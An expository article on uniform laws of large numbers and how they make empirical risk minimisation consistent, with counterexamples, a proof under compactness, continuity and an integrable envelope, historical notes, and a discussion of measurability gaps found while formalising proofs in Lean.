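# Uniform laws of large numbers and the consistency of empirical risk minimisation

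## Why is the ordinary law of large numbers not enough for learning from data?

By the ordinary law of large numbers, the average of a single quantity over a growing sample approaches its expected value. A uniform law extends this to a whole family of quantities, usually one for each value of some parameter, and guarantees that the largest gap between average and expected value in the family shrinks to zero. Statisticians use uniform laws to prove that a method which minimises an average over the data ends up near the best parameter once there is enough data. Least squares is such a method, and so is maximum likelihood after a change of sign.

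### Loss, risk and empirical risk

The data are n independent and identically distributed observations X_1, ..., X_n from an unknown distribution P. Handwritten digits from many writers roughly fit this description, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*. The chemical compounds that drug researchers have already tested do not, because someone chose them deliberately.

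The learner has to choose a parameter θ from a parameter set Θ. A loss function l(θ, x) gives the penalty that θ receives on observation x, and the risk R(θ) = E l(θ, X) is the expected penalty on a fresh observation from P. The learner wants a small risk but cannot compute it, since P is unknown. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the sample:

R_n(θ) = (1/n) [l(θ, X_1) + ... + l(θ, X_n)]

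Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses the empirical risk in place of the population risk. The learner chooses a parameter θ̂_n whose empirical risk is lowest, or nearly so.

Estimating a mean is about the simplest case. Let X have mean μ and variance σ², and take the squared loss l(θ, x) = (x − θ)². Expanding the squares gives

R(θ) = σ² + (θ − μ)²

R_n(θ) = s_n² + (θ − X̄)²

where X̄ is the sample mean and s_n² is the average squared deviation of the observations from X̄. Both curves are parabolas of the same shape. The risk is lowest at μ and the empirical risk at X̄, so ERM over the whole real line returns the sample mean.

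### The law at one fixed parameter

Suppose the learner fixes θ before seeing any data. The losses l(θ, X_1), l(θ, X_2), ... are then independent, identically distributed random variables with expectation R(θ). If the expectation of |l(θ, X)| is finite, R_n(θ) tends to R(θ) by the law of large numbers.

"Tends to" has two meanings for random quantities. Convergence in probability means that for every ε > 0, the probability that R_n(θ) and R(θ) differ by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. Almost sure convergence means that, with probability one, the sequence R_1(θ), R_2(θ), ... converges to R(θ) as an ordinary sequence of numbers. Almost sure convergence implies convergence in probability, but the converse is false. For example, suppose an alarm goes off on day n with probability 1/n, independently of all other days, and let the signal be 1 on days when it goes off and 0 otherwise. The signal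 converges to 0 in probability because 1/n goes to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... diverges, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the alarm almost surely goes off infinitely often, and the signal does not converge to 0 almost surely. The law of large numbers holds in both senses. The almost sure version is called the strong law, and the version in probability is called the weak law.

### Choosing and scoring with the same sample

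An ERM learner chooses θ after seeing the sample, by minimising the average loss on it. We would then like to use that minimum average loss to estimate the risk of the chosen θ.

In the mean example, the expectation of R_n(θ) equals R(θ) for any fixed θ. At the sample mean, however, the empirical risk is s_n², whose expectation is (1 − 1/n)σ², while the risk is σ² + (X̄ − μ)², whose expectation is (1 + 1/n)σ². With ten observations and σ² = 1, the chosen parameter has an average loss of 0.9 on the sample and 1.1 on fresh data. This optimism of 2σ²/n fades as n grows because of the particular form of squared loss, and the law of large numbers at fixed parameters does not imply that it will.

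Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together on pattern recognition at Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences in 1962, and their colleagues saw no need to correct for the algorithm's choice of decision rule. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount a heated discussion in the summer of 1965, when Yakov Khurgin, a Moscow professor, argued that a probabilistic statement true of every decision rule must also be true of the rule that the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis replied that a person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person met at random in a Moscow venereal clinic is much more likely to have it.

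A rule that errs on 10% of cases has a chance of 0.9^50, about 0.5%, of classifying 50 independent cases without a mistake. Among a thousand such rules, on average about five will classify all 50 cases correctly, and a learner who looks for rules that made no mistakes on those cases will find them. For this reason, Vapnik and Chervonenkis multiplied the failure probability of a single rule by the number of rules.

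Khurgin's argument reverses the order of two quantifiers. Under the ordinary law, for each θ, nearly every large sample is good, but the learner needs nearly every large sample to be good for all θ at once. Different parameters can have different misleading samples, and if Θ is infinite, every sample may be misleading for some θ. Almost sure convergence does not solve this problem, because each θ then has an exceptional set of probability zero, and uncountably many such sets can have a union of probability one.

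In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can do no better than guessing. X is uniform on [0, 1], and its label is −1 below one half and +1 otherwise. The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the learner may choose any function. One possible choice is a lookup table that gives the correct label at every sample point and +1 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may select it, but it mislabels almost every new point below one half, and its risk is 1/2 for every n. The ordinary law does apply to any such table fixed before the sample is drawn, so that table's empirical risk tends to its true risk of 1/2. ERM fails here only because the table is chosen after seeing the data.

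### A spike that moves

The minimiser depends on the entire random curve R_n, as Bloem-Reddy, in *Consistency of M- and Z-estimators*, stresses, and convergence at each separate point says rather little about a whole curve. One can see this without any probability. Let R(θ) = 1 − θ on the interval [0, 1], which is lowest at θ = 1, and for n ≥ 2 let

g_n(θ) = 1 − θ − 2 max(0, 1 − |nθ − 1|)

The last term adds a triangular dip to the line between 0 and 2/n, with a maximum depth of 2 at 1/n. Every g_n is continuous.

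At θ = 0 the dip is always zero. At any other θ the dip has moved past once n reaches 2/θ, and from then on g_n(θ) equals R(θ) exactly. So g_n converges to R at every point of [0, 1], which is called pointwise convergence. But no single n works for every θ, because 2/θ grows without limit as θ approaches 0. For example, n = 4 is enough at θ = 0.5, while θ = 0.001 requires n = 2,000.

For every n, the minimiser of g_n is at the bottom of the dip, θ = 1/n, so the minimisers converge to 0, the opposite end of the interval from the true minimiser. The value of R at 1/n is 1 − 1/n, which increases towards 1, the maximum of R on [0, 1]. A learner who minimised g_n would therefore do worse as n grew, even though g_n converges to R at every point.

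The functions g_n are arbitrary, and sample averages behave better than arbitrary functions. *A plug-in uniform law of large numbers*, a statistician's blog post, explains the difference for functions with jumps: as the sample grows, new data points are added but the existing ones stay where they are. Something similar holds for dips. Each observation has weight 1/n in R_n, so for a single observation to create a dip of depth 2 at a new place, its loss there would have to be about 2n lower than usual. This is impossible for large n if the loss is bounded, but it can happen if the loss is unbounded, and certain likelihoods fail in this way.

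### The uniform gap

To rule out the moving spike, one has to control the largest discrepancy over the whole parameter set. This is the uniform gap,

Δ_n = sup over θ in Θ of |R_n(θ) − R(θ)|

where "sup" is the supremum, the least number that no discrepancy exceeds. (Reading it as "maximum" does little harm.) A uniform law of large numbers states that Δ_n tends to zero, in probability for a weak law and almost surely for a strong one. With g_n in place of R_n, the moving spike has a gap of exactly 2 for every n.

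The gap helps because the ERM choice, however the learner arrived at it, is a member of Θ. It follows at once that

|R_n(θ̂_n) − R(θ̂_n)| ≤ Δ_n

and the dependence between θ̂_n and the sample no longer matters. Wellner (2001), in *Some Uniform Strong Laws of Large Numbers*, uses the same step for any sequence of estimators that converges to some θ_0. If R is continuous at θ_0, a strong uniform law makes the average loss at the estimator converge to R(θ_0), and the strong law at each fixed θ does not. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) separates two benefits of uniform convergence. One is that the training error of the selected hypothesis probably indicates its true error, which is the inequality above. The other is that ERM probably finds a nearly best hypothesis, and that takes one more short argument.

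The method bounds the gap between empirical and true risk at the worst parameter in Θ, even though the learner will use only one parameter. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) therefore describes it as "simple, though loose". The looseness often doesn't matter when the goal is to prove consistency without a rate of convergence.

When does Δ_n go to zero? If Θ is finite, always, provided each loss has a finite expectation. Shi, in *Some Useful Asymptotic Theory*, calls this the trivial case: the largest of K discrepancies is at most their sum, and the ordinary law sends each of the K terms to zero. For an infinite Θ the mean example is instructive, because subtracting the two parabolas removes the θ² term:

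R_n(θ) − R(θ) = A_n − 2θ(X̄ − μ)

Here A_n is the average of the X_i² minus the expectation of X². If Θ is the interval [−B, B], the largest absolute value of this expression is

Δ_n = |A_n| + 2B|X̄ − μ|

Applying the ordinary law to X and to X² shows that Δ_n converges to zero, which controls the error at infinitely many parameter values at once. If Θ is the whole real line, however, Δ_n is infinite unless X̄ equals μ exactly. The uniform law then fails, but the sample mean still converges to μ, so ERM can succeed without a uniform law.

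Unlike the line, the interval is compact, meaning that every open cover of it has a finite subcover. So if we surround each point of a compact set with an open neighbourhood, however small, finitely many of those neighbourhoods cover the whole set. In Euclidean space, the compact sets are exactly the closed and bounded ones. The blog post describes a compact set as having no remote edges where strange things can happen.

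A bounded parameter set is not enough for a uniform law, as Shi shows with the function x/θ for θ in (0, 1]. The discrepancy at θ is |X̄ − μ|/θ, which grows without limit as θ approaches the missing endpoint 0. The set (0, 1] also fails the covering definition of compactness. The intervals from θ/2 to 2θ, one for each θ in the set, cover it, but any finite selection of them leaves out the points closest to zero.

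Compactness reduces infinitely many parameters to finitely many neighbourhoods, but this is useful only if the loss varies little within each neighbourhood. Continuity helps to limit that variation. The loss is continuous in θ if, for each observation x, a small enough change in θ changes l(θ, x) by as little as one likes. Compactness and continuity are not sufficient for arbitrary functions. In the moving spike example, the set is compact and every g_n is continuous, but the sides of the dip have slope 2n, which grows without bound. The standard theorem therefore applies to averages of one fixed loss that is continuous in θ, and it also requires a bound on the size of the loss.

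### From distribution functions to learning machines

The first uniform law was about distribution functions. In 1933 Valery Glivenko proved, for continuous distributions, that the share of a sample at or below t converges to the true probability uniformly in t, almost surely. Francesco Cantelli extended the result to all distributions the same year, as Gaenssler and Wellner (2006) record in *Glivenko–Cantelli Theorems*. A statistician may therefore use the data to choose an interval's endpoints and still estimate its probability, as the lecture notes *Glivenko-Cantelli Theorem* point out. Abraham Wald proved the consistency of maximum likelihood in 1949 from conditions that bound the log-likelihood on one side only. Sources disagree about who first proved the uniform law for a compact Θ and a continuous loss. Wellner credits Lucien Le Cam, citing a 1953 paper, while Shi traces the law and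 its method of proof to Robert Jennrich's 1969 paper on nonlinear least squares. According to *Nonlinear Least-Squares Estimation*, Jennrich proved strong consistency of the least-squares estimator assuming a compact Θ, continuous regression functions, independent errors of finite variance, and a further condition to tell parameters apart. Vapnik and Chervonenkis reached the subject through their work on learning machines. Their three-page announcement of 1968 already described a uniform law as necessary for constructing learning algorithms, and Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, considers it the true beginning of statistical learning theory. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) gave the full proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, which replaced compactness and continuity with a count of how many different subsets a class of events can pick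 out of a finite sample. For half-lines and a sample of size n, that count is only n + 1, and Glivenko's theorem follows as a special case.

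## What does the theorem assume, and how is it proved?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted subsets. The older uniform law relies instead on a compact parameter set and a loss that varies continuously with the parameter. Its simplest version is for a bounded loss. Let X_1, X_2, ... be independent observations from one distribution P, and suppose that

- Θ is a compact set in Euclidean space;
- l(θ, x) is continuous in θ for every observation x;
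- l(θ, x) is measurable in x for every parameter θ;
- |l(θ, x)| ≤ M for all θ and x, where M is a constant.

Then the risk R is continuous on Θ, and the uniform gap Δ_n tends to zero almost surely.

A function of x is measurable if P assigns a probability to every event of the form "the function is at most c". Without this property, l(θ, X) would not be a random variable and R(θ) would be undefined. Losses given by formulas are practically always measurable in x.

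The bound M excludes squared loss on unbounded data, so the general version replaces it with an envelope. This is a measurable function F(x) such that

|l(θ, x)| ≤ F(x) for every θ in Θ, and E F(X) < ∞

The constant M is the special case F(x) = M. Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, call the requirement a dominance condition, also known as domination. Tausk (2024), in *A Uniform Law of Large Numbers*, proves the almost sure theorem in this form, but lets the continuity and the envelope bound fail on a set of x with probability zero.

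The smallest envelope is the supremum of |l(θ, x)| over θ, so domination means that

E sup over θ in Θ of |l(θ, X)| < ∞

The order of expectation and supremum matters because the worst parameter may differ from one observation to the next, so the expected worst loss can be infinite even if every parameter has an expected loss of at most 1. In an example of this kind by Tausk, on a compact set, the uniform gap never falls below 1.

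### Finding an envelope

For the squared loss (x − θ)² on Θ = [−B, B], the largest loss at a given x is (|x| + B)². Its expectation is finite exactly when X has a finite second moment, the same condition required in the direct calculation with two parabolas.

Shi works out a less obvious case, the regression of y on a power of x. The loss is (y − a x^θ)², with a between −C and C and θ between 0 and C. An envelope is

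F(x, y) = 2y² + 2C² max(|x|, 1)^(2C)

So y needs a finite second moment and |x| needs a finite moment of order 2C. If C = 1, a finite second moment of x is enough, but if C = 3, x needs a finite sixth moment. Θ is compact for every C, but a larger Θ requires thinner tails in the data.

Heavy tails in the data need not be fatal, though, because only the tails of the loss count. The Cauchy distribution has no mean at all. Its negative log density with location μ and scale σ is

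ln π + ln σ + ln(1 + ((x − μ)/σ)²)

and this grows only logarithmically in x. If μ and σ are bounded and σ stays away from zero, Newey and McFadden give an envelope of the form C_1 + ln(C_2 + C_3 x²), which has a finite expectation under the Cauchy distribution. The uniform law therefore holds for this likelihood.

Newey and McFadden call domination a "regularity condition" rather than a "substantive restriction", because it requires only that certain moments exist. That seems fair for the Cauchy model but less fair for the power regression, where someone who knows only that x has a finite second moment can use this envelope only if C is at most 1. Newey and McFadden encounter the same problem in a model of consumption and asset returns, where the risk-aversion parameter is an exponent and the moment condition may limit how large or small it can be.

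### The proof

The proof reduces the problem to finitely many neighbourhoods, and its main tool is the dominated convergence theorem. By this theorem, if random variables Y_1, Y_2, ... converge almost surely to Y, and some random variable Z with finite expectation satisfies |Y_k| ≤ Z for all k, then E Y_k converges to E Y.

Fix ε > 0.

Step 1: small balls. For θ in Θ and r > 0, let B(θ, r) be the set of parameters in Θ at distance less than r from θ. Define the oscillation of the loss on this ball as

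H_r(θ, x) = sup over θ' in B(θ, r) of |l(θ', x) − l(θ, x)|

For a fixed x, the oscillation tends to zero as r shrinks, because the loss is continuous at θ. How fast it shrinks depends on x, and there may be no radius that works for all observations. The envelope gets around this. Both losses in the difference are at most F(x) in absolute value, so H_r(θ, x) ≤ 2F(x), and dominated convergence gives

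E H_r(θ, X) → 0 as r → 0

So every θ has a radius r(θ) at which the expected oscillation is less than ε. This step uses continuity and domination.

The proof also shows that R is continuous. For θ' in B(θ, r), |R(θ') − R(θ)| is at most E |l(θ', X) − l(θ, X)|, which is at most E H_r(θ, X), and this bound tends to zero as r does.

Step 2 is the only step that uses the compactness of Θ. The balls B(θ, r(θ)), one for each θ in Θ, cover Θ, so by compactness finitely many of them cover it. Let θ_1, ..., θ_K be the centres of these balls, and write H_k(x) for the oscillation on the ball around θ_k. The number K depends on ε, the loss and P, but not on n or the sample.

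Step 3: the ordinary law, 2K times. By the strong law of large numbers, almost surely and for every k,

R_n(θ_k) → R(θ_k)

(1/n) [H_k(X_1) + ... + H_k(X_n)] → E H_k(X) < ε

The strong law needs finite expectations, which the envelope guarantees because the losses are at most F and the oscillations at most 2F. It also needs independent observations with a common distribution, and this is where the proof uses independence. Each of the 2K limits may fail on an event of probability zero, but the union of these finitely many events also has probability zero.

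Step 4: from the centres to all of Θ. Take any θ in Θ, even one that depends on the sample. It lies in the ball around some θ_k, and by the triangle inequality

|R_n(θ) − R(θ)| ≤ |R_n(θ) − R_n(θ_k)| + |R_n(θ_k) − R(θ_k)| + |R(θ_k) − R(θ)|

Moving from θ to θ_k changes the empirical risk by at most the sample average of H_k, and it changes the risk by at most E H_k(X), which is less than ε. Therefore

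Δ_n ≤ max over k of (1/n) [H_k(X_1) + ... + H_k(X_n)] + max over k of |R_n(θ_k) − R(θ_k)| + ε

The right-hand side no longer contains θ. As n grows, the largest average oscillation tends to a number below ε, and the largest discrepancy at the centres tends to zero. So the limit superior of Δ_n, the largest limit of any of its subsequences, is almost surely at most 2ε.

In step 5, we repeat the argument with ε = 1/m for every positive integer m. The exceptional events are countable in number and each has probability zero, so their union also has probability zero. Outside that union, the limit superior of Δ_n is at most 2/m for every m. Hence Δ_n tends to zero almost surely, which completes the proof.

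Tausk's proof ends with a bound of 4ε, where this version has 2ε. Tausk works at a finite n, where the averages are only within ε of their limits, which adds 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, either bound proves the theorem. Neither version gives a rate of convergence, because dominated convergence does not determine how small r(θ) must be, and K cannot be bounded without the radii.

This argument fails for the moving spike because the spike's dip eventually fits inside any fixed ball around 0, so the oscillation of g_n on the ball stays close to 2. This cannot happen for averages of a fixed loss, because the oscillation of R_n on a fixed ball is at most twice the average of the individual oscillations from the centre, and by step 3 that average converges to a limit below ε.

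Wellner first proves that the averages do not end up far above their expectations, then changes signs to prove that they do not end up far below. Each half of the proof needs an envelope on only one side.

Rust (1997), in *Proof of the Uniform Law of Large Numbers*, sketches a more abstract proof in a comment. The proof treats each curve l(·, X_i) − R(·) as a single random object in the space of continuous functions on Θ, and measures the size of a curve by its largest absolute value. The average of the first n curves is R_n − R, and its size is Δ_n. A strong law for random elements of such a space (a separable Banach space) then implies that Δ_n tends to zero, provided the size of one curve has a finite expectation, which is the domination condition again.

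Seen this way, domination turns out to be necessary as well, at least for the almost sure statement. Let D_n be the size of the nth curve. The nth curve equals n(R_n − R) − (n − 1)(R_{n−1} − R), and dividing by n gives

D_n / n ≤ Δ_n + Δ_{n−1}

If Δ_n tends to zero almost surely, then so does D_n/n, and D_n exceeds n only finitely often. The D_n are independent with a common distribution, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the probabilities P(D_1 > n) have a finite sum, and so E D_1 is finite. R is a uniform limit of continuous functions, so it is continuous and therefore bounded on the compact set Θ. Adding that bound to D_1 gives an envelope with finite expectation. For a continuous loss on a compact set, the strong uniform law therefore holds if and only if the loss has an integrable envelope, although convergence in probability can sometimes hold without one.

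### The sinusoid as a test case

It helps to take one loss and remove the hypotheses in turn. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let the parameter w be a frequency, and let

l(w, x) = sin(2πwx)

The loss is continuous in w and never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For w > 0 its risk is

R(w) = (1 − cos 2πw) / (2πw)

This is zero at every positive integer w, because the sine then goes through w complete periods on [0, 1].

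The theorem applies if w is restricted to a closed interval [1, W], and the steps of its proof are then explicit. Changing the frequency from w to w' changes the loss at x by at most 2π|w' − w|x, and X has mean 1/2, so the expected oscillation on a ball of radius r is less than πr. For ε = 0.1, a radius of 0.1/π, about 0.032, is small enough at every w. Covering [1, 10] takes 142 balls of that radius, and covering [1, 1000] takes 15,693.

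If w can instead take any value in [1, ∞), the loss is still bounded and continuous, and the same radius works for every w, so step 1 still holds. But no finite number of balls of this radius covers the half-line, and the uniform law fails.

To see how badly, use a theorem of Leopold Kronecker on multiples of irrational numbers. Suppose that no equation

q_0 + q_1 x_1 + ... + q_n x_n = 0

holds with rational coefficients, apart from the one whose coefficients are all zero. Then for any targets t_1, ..., t_n between 0 and 1 and any δ > 0, there is a positive integer w such that each w x_i is within δ of t_i, up to a whole number. A uniform sample satisfies the condition almost surely. There are only countably many rational equations, and each one holds with probability zero.

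With every target set to 1/4, Kronecker's theorem gives an integer w at which all n losses are as close to 1 as we like, because the sine of a quarter turn is 1. The empirical risk at this w is equally close to 1, but the risk is exactly 0. The gap Δ_n is therefore at least 1, however large n is.

With two observations the frequency need not be large. If x_1 = 0.414 and x_2 = 0.732 (the decimal parts of √2 and √3), then w = 3 gives losses of about 1.00 and 0.94. A suitable frequency is harder to find with more observations. For a given integer w, the probability that ten observations all land within 0.1 of a quarter turn is 0.2^10, about one in ten million, and all ten losses then exceed 0.8. We can therefore expect about ten such frequencies among the integers up to a hundred million. The interval [1, 10^8] satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so the gap over it tends to zero, but a sample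 of ten gives almost no information about the worst frequency in the interval.

An ERM learner minimises the empirical risk, so it would aim for three quarters of a turn, where the sine is −1. On [1, ∞) it can push the empirical risk as close to −1 as desired, using a frequency whose true risk is about 0. This choice does no harm, because 0 is the lowest true risk on [1, ∞), but the learner wrongly estimates that risk to be close to −1.

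Tausk has a similar counterexample that needs no number theory. The parameters are the positive integers, and the losses are a sequence of continuous functions that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1] with values between −1 and 1. For any sample, some function in the sequence is nearly 0 at all the observations and nearly 1 outside small intervals around them. Again the loss is bounded and the gap is at least 1 for every n.

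Making the parameter set compact is not enough to give uniform convergence for the sinusoid. The substitution θ = 1/w turns the half-line [1, ∞) into (0, 1], and adding the endpoint θ = 0 gives the compact set [0, 1]. The loss is now sin(2πx/θ) for θ > 0, and at θ = 0 it may take any value, say 0, so it is still bounded. But relabelling the parameters changes no loss, so the gap over (0, 1] is the same as the gap over [1, ∞), and Δ_n is still at least 1.

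This time the loss is discontinuous in θ only at θ = 0. For any x > 0, it swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as θ approaches 0, so no choice of l(0, x) makes it continuous there. Step 1 of the proof fails at this parameter. The ball around 0 contains parameters with a loss of 1 at x however small its radius r is, so H_r(0, x) = 1 for every x > 0, and the expected oscillation stays at 1. The risk is still continuous at 0, since R is at most θ/π in the new parametrisation, so assuming a continuous risk cannot replace assuming a continuous loss.

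Adding an endpoint does work when the loss has a limit there. For example, the loss l(w, x) = e^(−wx) on w ≥ 1 tends to 0 as w grows, for every x > 0. One can therefore add the parameter w = ∞ with loss 0 and obtain a compact set on which the loss is continuous for every x except x = 0, which has probability zero. The uniform law then holds on the whole half-line. Tausk points out that the theorem covers a non-compact Θ whenever such an extension exists. In a sense one always exists, because the Stone–Čech compactification adds enough points to extend any bounded continuous function. But it usually adds so many that some points have no shrinking sequence of neighbourhoods that eventually fits inside every neighbourhood of the point, and step 1 needs such a sequence to apply dominated convergence.

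### Why suprema must be measurable

The oscillation H_r and the gap Δ_n are suprema over uncountably many parameters. A supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable, but a supremum of uncountably many may not be. If H_r and Δ_n are not measurable, then "the expectation of H_r" and "the probability that Δ_n exceeds 0.1" are undefined.

The problem does not arise when the loss is continuous in θ. Θ contains a countable dense set, meaning one with points arbitrarily close to every parameter, and a continuous function has the same supremum over that set as over all of Θ. The same argument applies to each ball. Tausk and Wellner both rely on it, so the continuity hypothesis serves two purposes in the theorem.

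Without continuity in θ, the loss can be measurable in x at each θ while its supremum over θ is not. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let Θ = [0, 1], and let A be a non-measurable subset of [0, 1] (such sets exist, given the axiom of choice). Let the loss be 1 if x = θ and θ belongs to A, and 0 otherwise. For each θ the loss is zero except perhaps at a single x, so it is measurable. But the supremum over θ is 1 exactly when x belongs to A, so it is not measurable. The uniform law still holds in this example, because the observations are almost surely distinct and so no empirical risk exceeds 1/n. The proof fails, however, because it uses the expectation of an oscillation, which is undefined here.

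The example matters for the best-known version of the theorem in econometrics. Jennrich's theorem of 1969 assumed a continuous loss, which makes the suprema measurable. In a 1985 paper on diagnostic tests for maximum likelihood models, George Tauchen weakened this hypothesis to continuity at each θ with probability one. As Shi recounts, Tauchen also assumed a separability condition, due to Peter Huber, that keeps the suprema measurable. Newey and McFadden then used Tauchen's result in their handbook chapter, but left out the separability condition without replacing it. Their version allows matrix-valued functions and concludes convergence in probability, and many econometricians know the theorem by its number there, Lemma 2.4.

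Shi rejects a footnote in the chapter on this point and argues that Tauchen's proof fails without the assumption that the suprema are measurable. Outer probability, which assigns to any set the smallest probability of an event containing it, does not repair the proof, because dominated convergence fails for it. A decreasing sequence of sets can have an empty intersection even though every set has outer probability 1. The indicator functions then tend to zero everywhere, while their outer expectations stay at 1. Shi knows of no correct proof of the lemma as printed and adds measurability of the suprema as a separate hypothesis. This changes little for applied work, since the extra hypothesis holds automatically for a continuous loss and is usually easy to check for other losses.

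### A textbook proof in Lean

Gaps of this kind are easy to overlook on paper. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, looked for them by rewriting five classical results of statistics in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs in which a small program checks every step. To use dominated convergence in Lean, the user has to prove that the functions are measurable, that they converge pointwise to the limit, and that they are dominated by a function with a finite integral. Lemma 2.4 does not provide the proof of measurability for the oscillations in step 1.

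The finding that Coretto calls the sharpest concerns the uniform law. It arose in the usual proof that a maximum likelihood estimator is asymptotically normal, meaning that its error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. Take the loss to be the negative log density with a one-dimensional parameter, and write θ_0 for the true value. At an interior minimum the derivative of the empirical risk is zero, and the mean value theorem gives

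0 = R_n'(θ̂_n) = R_n'(θ_0) + R_n''(θ̃_n) (θ̂_n − θ_0)

where θ̃_n is some point between θ̂_n and θ_0. The central limit theorem handles R_n'(θ_0). The textbook argument then says that R_n''(θ̃_n) converges to the expected second derivative at θ_0 "by the law of large numbers".

When Coretto reached this line, no theorem in Lean justified it. The point θ̃_n varies with the sample, so applying the strong law there repeats Khurgin's 1965 mistake in another setting. To confirm that the order matters, Coretto used Lean to check a counterexample in which the functions f_n tend to 0 at every fixed θ and the points a_n tend to 0, but f_n(a_n) = 1 for every n.

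The repair requires that the second derivatives converge uniformly near θ_0, that their limit is continuous at θ_0, and that θ̃_n tends to θ_0. The uniform law provides the first two conditions if the second derivative of the loss is continuous in θ and has an integrable envelope on a compact neighbourhood of θ_0. Mathlib, the main library of checked mathematics for Lean, contained no uniform law of large numbers, so Coretto proved a simpler substitute, which assumes that a single constant bounds the slopes of all the functions in the family. On a compact interval, such a family converges uniformly if it converges at every point.

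The textbook theorem still holds. Coretto finds the phrase in Lehmann and Casella's *Theory of Point Estimation* and in a derivation that accompanies a theorem in van der Vaart's *Asymptotic Statistics*, and in both cases the theorem assumes the condition that justifies the step. Van der Vaart's formal proof handles θ̃_n explicitly, by bounding the third derivative. Other sources state the required result explicitly, including Newey and McFadden, who give a separate lemma for averages evaluated at a random parameter. But a reader cannot tell from the citation which hypothesis the step uses.

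Coretto counted 32 conditions with mathematical content in the five proofs. The sources state 22 of them and assume 9 without stating them. The remaining condition, that the pointwise law does not apply to a parameter that depends on the sample, has no basis in the sources cited for it. AI tools drafted the classification and Coretto checked it against the books. The five proofs were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common such gaps are in statistics, and Coretto does not claim that they do. Mathlib still had no uniform law in October 2026, and Coretto lists one for losses with an integrable envelope among the first things a library for statistics should add.

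## How does uniform convergence make empirical risk minimisation consistent?

Once one knows that the uniform gap Δ_n tends to zero, the consistency of ERM follows in a few lines. Write R* for the lowest risk in Θ, or its infimum if no parameter attains it. Suppose the learner's choice θ̂_n has an empirical risk within η_n of the lowest:

R_n(θ̂_n) ≤ inf over θ in Θ of R_n(θ) + η_n

The slack η_n ≥ 0 allows for an optimiser that stops early, and for cases where R_n has no minimum. For any θ in Θ,

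R(θ̂_n) ≤ R_n(θ̂_n) + Δ_n ≤ R_n(θ) + η_n + Δ_n ≤ R(θ) + η_n + 2Δ_n

Swapping risk for empirical risk, or back again, costs at most Δ_n, and the middle inequality is the definition of θ̂_n. Since θ was arbitrary, we can bring R(θ) as close to R* as we like, and so

R(θ̂_n) − R* ≤ 2Δ_n + η_n

The left-hand side is the excess risk of θ̂_n. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the same derivation for exact minimisers, where η_n = 0.

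With Δ_n = 0.03 and η_n = 0.01, the excess risk is at most 2Δ_n + η_n = 0.07, and it can equal 0.07. Let parameter A have risk 0.20 and parameter B have risk 0.27. If the empirical risk is 0.03 too high for A and 0.03 too low for B, their empirical risks are 0.23 and 0.24. A learner that accepts any parameter whose empirical risk is within 0.01 of the lowest may then choose B, which has an excess risk of 0.07.

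The bound is usually much larger than the actual excess risk. In the mean example with standard normal data, Θ = [−1, 1] and n = 10,000, the sample mean X̄ has a standard deviation of 0.01, and A_n, the error in the average of the squares, has a standard deviation of about 0.014. If both are off by one standard deviation, Δ_n = 0.014 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.034 and the bound is 0.068, while the actual excess risk is X̄² = 0.0001. Some of the gap comes from A_n, which shifts the empirical risk of every parameter by the same amount and so doesn't affect which parameter has the lowest.

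If Δ_n and η_n tend to zero in probability, so does the excess risk, and the same is true for almost sure convergence. Duchi (2021) states the result in this form, for approximate minimisers, in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers*. It needs no compactness or continuity beyond what was used to prove the uniform law, and R need not have a minimiser, let alone a unique one. The inequality holds for every sample, so it doesn't matter how the learner breaks ties.

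The lowest average loss on the sample is also a consistent estimate of R*, because |R_n(θ̂_n) − R*| ≤ Δ_n + η_n. Without a uniform law, this estimate can be inconsistent even when the chosen parameter is as good as any other, as in the example of the sinusoid on [1, ∞).

Lecture notes from Stanford split the excess risk in a way that shows where uniformity matters. If θ* is a minimiser of R, then

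R(θ̂_n) − R(θ*) = [R(θ̂_n) − R_n(θ̂_n)] + [R_n(θ̂_n) − R_n(θ*)] + [R_n(θ*) − R(θ*)]

The difference R_n(θ*) − R(θ*) tends to zero by the ordinary law of large numbers, since θ* does not depend on the sample. The difference between the empirical risks, R_n(θ̂_n) − R_n(θ*), is at most η_n. Only the remaining term, R(θ̂_n) − R_n(θ̂_n), needs a uniform law, and it adds to the excess risk only when the empirical risk at θ̂_n is below the true risk.

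### From the risk to the parameter

A parameter with low excess risk can be far from the best one. For example, the risk R(θ) = θ²/(1 + θ⁴) on the real line has its only minimiser at 0, but it also tends to zero as |θ| grows. The parameters 0.01 and 100 both have an excess risk of about 0.0001.

To rule this out, parameters far from the minimisers must have a risk that is higher by some fixed amount. Compactness and continuity are enough for that. Let Θ be compact and R continuous, let Θ* be the set of all minimisers of R, and fix ε > 0. The parameters at distance ε or more from Θ* form a closed subset of a compact set, so they form a compact set themselves. If there are any, R attains a lowest value among them, and this value exceeds R* because none of them is a minimiser. Call the difference the risk gap:

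γ(ε) = min {R(θ) : θ at distance at least ε from Θ*} − R* > 0

Now suppose that Δ_n < γ(ε)/3. A parameter θ at distance ε or more from Θ* has

R_n(θ) > R(θ) − γ(ε)/3 ≥ R* + 2γ(ε)/3

while a true minimiser θ* has

R_n(θ*) < R* + γ(ε)/3

So every parameter whose empirical risk is within γ(ε)/3 of the lowest, including every minimiser of R_n, lies within ε of Θ*. Under a strong uniform law, Δ_n eventually stays below γ(ε)/3 for every ε, so if the slack η_n also tends to zero, the distance from θ̂_n to Θ* tends to zero almost surely. Under a weak law, the distance tends to zero in probability. This result is called the argmin theorem, or the argmax theorem by authors who maximise.

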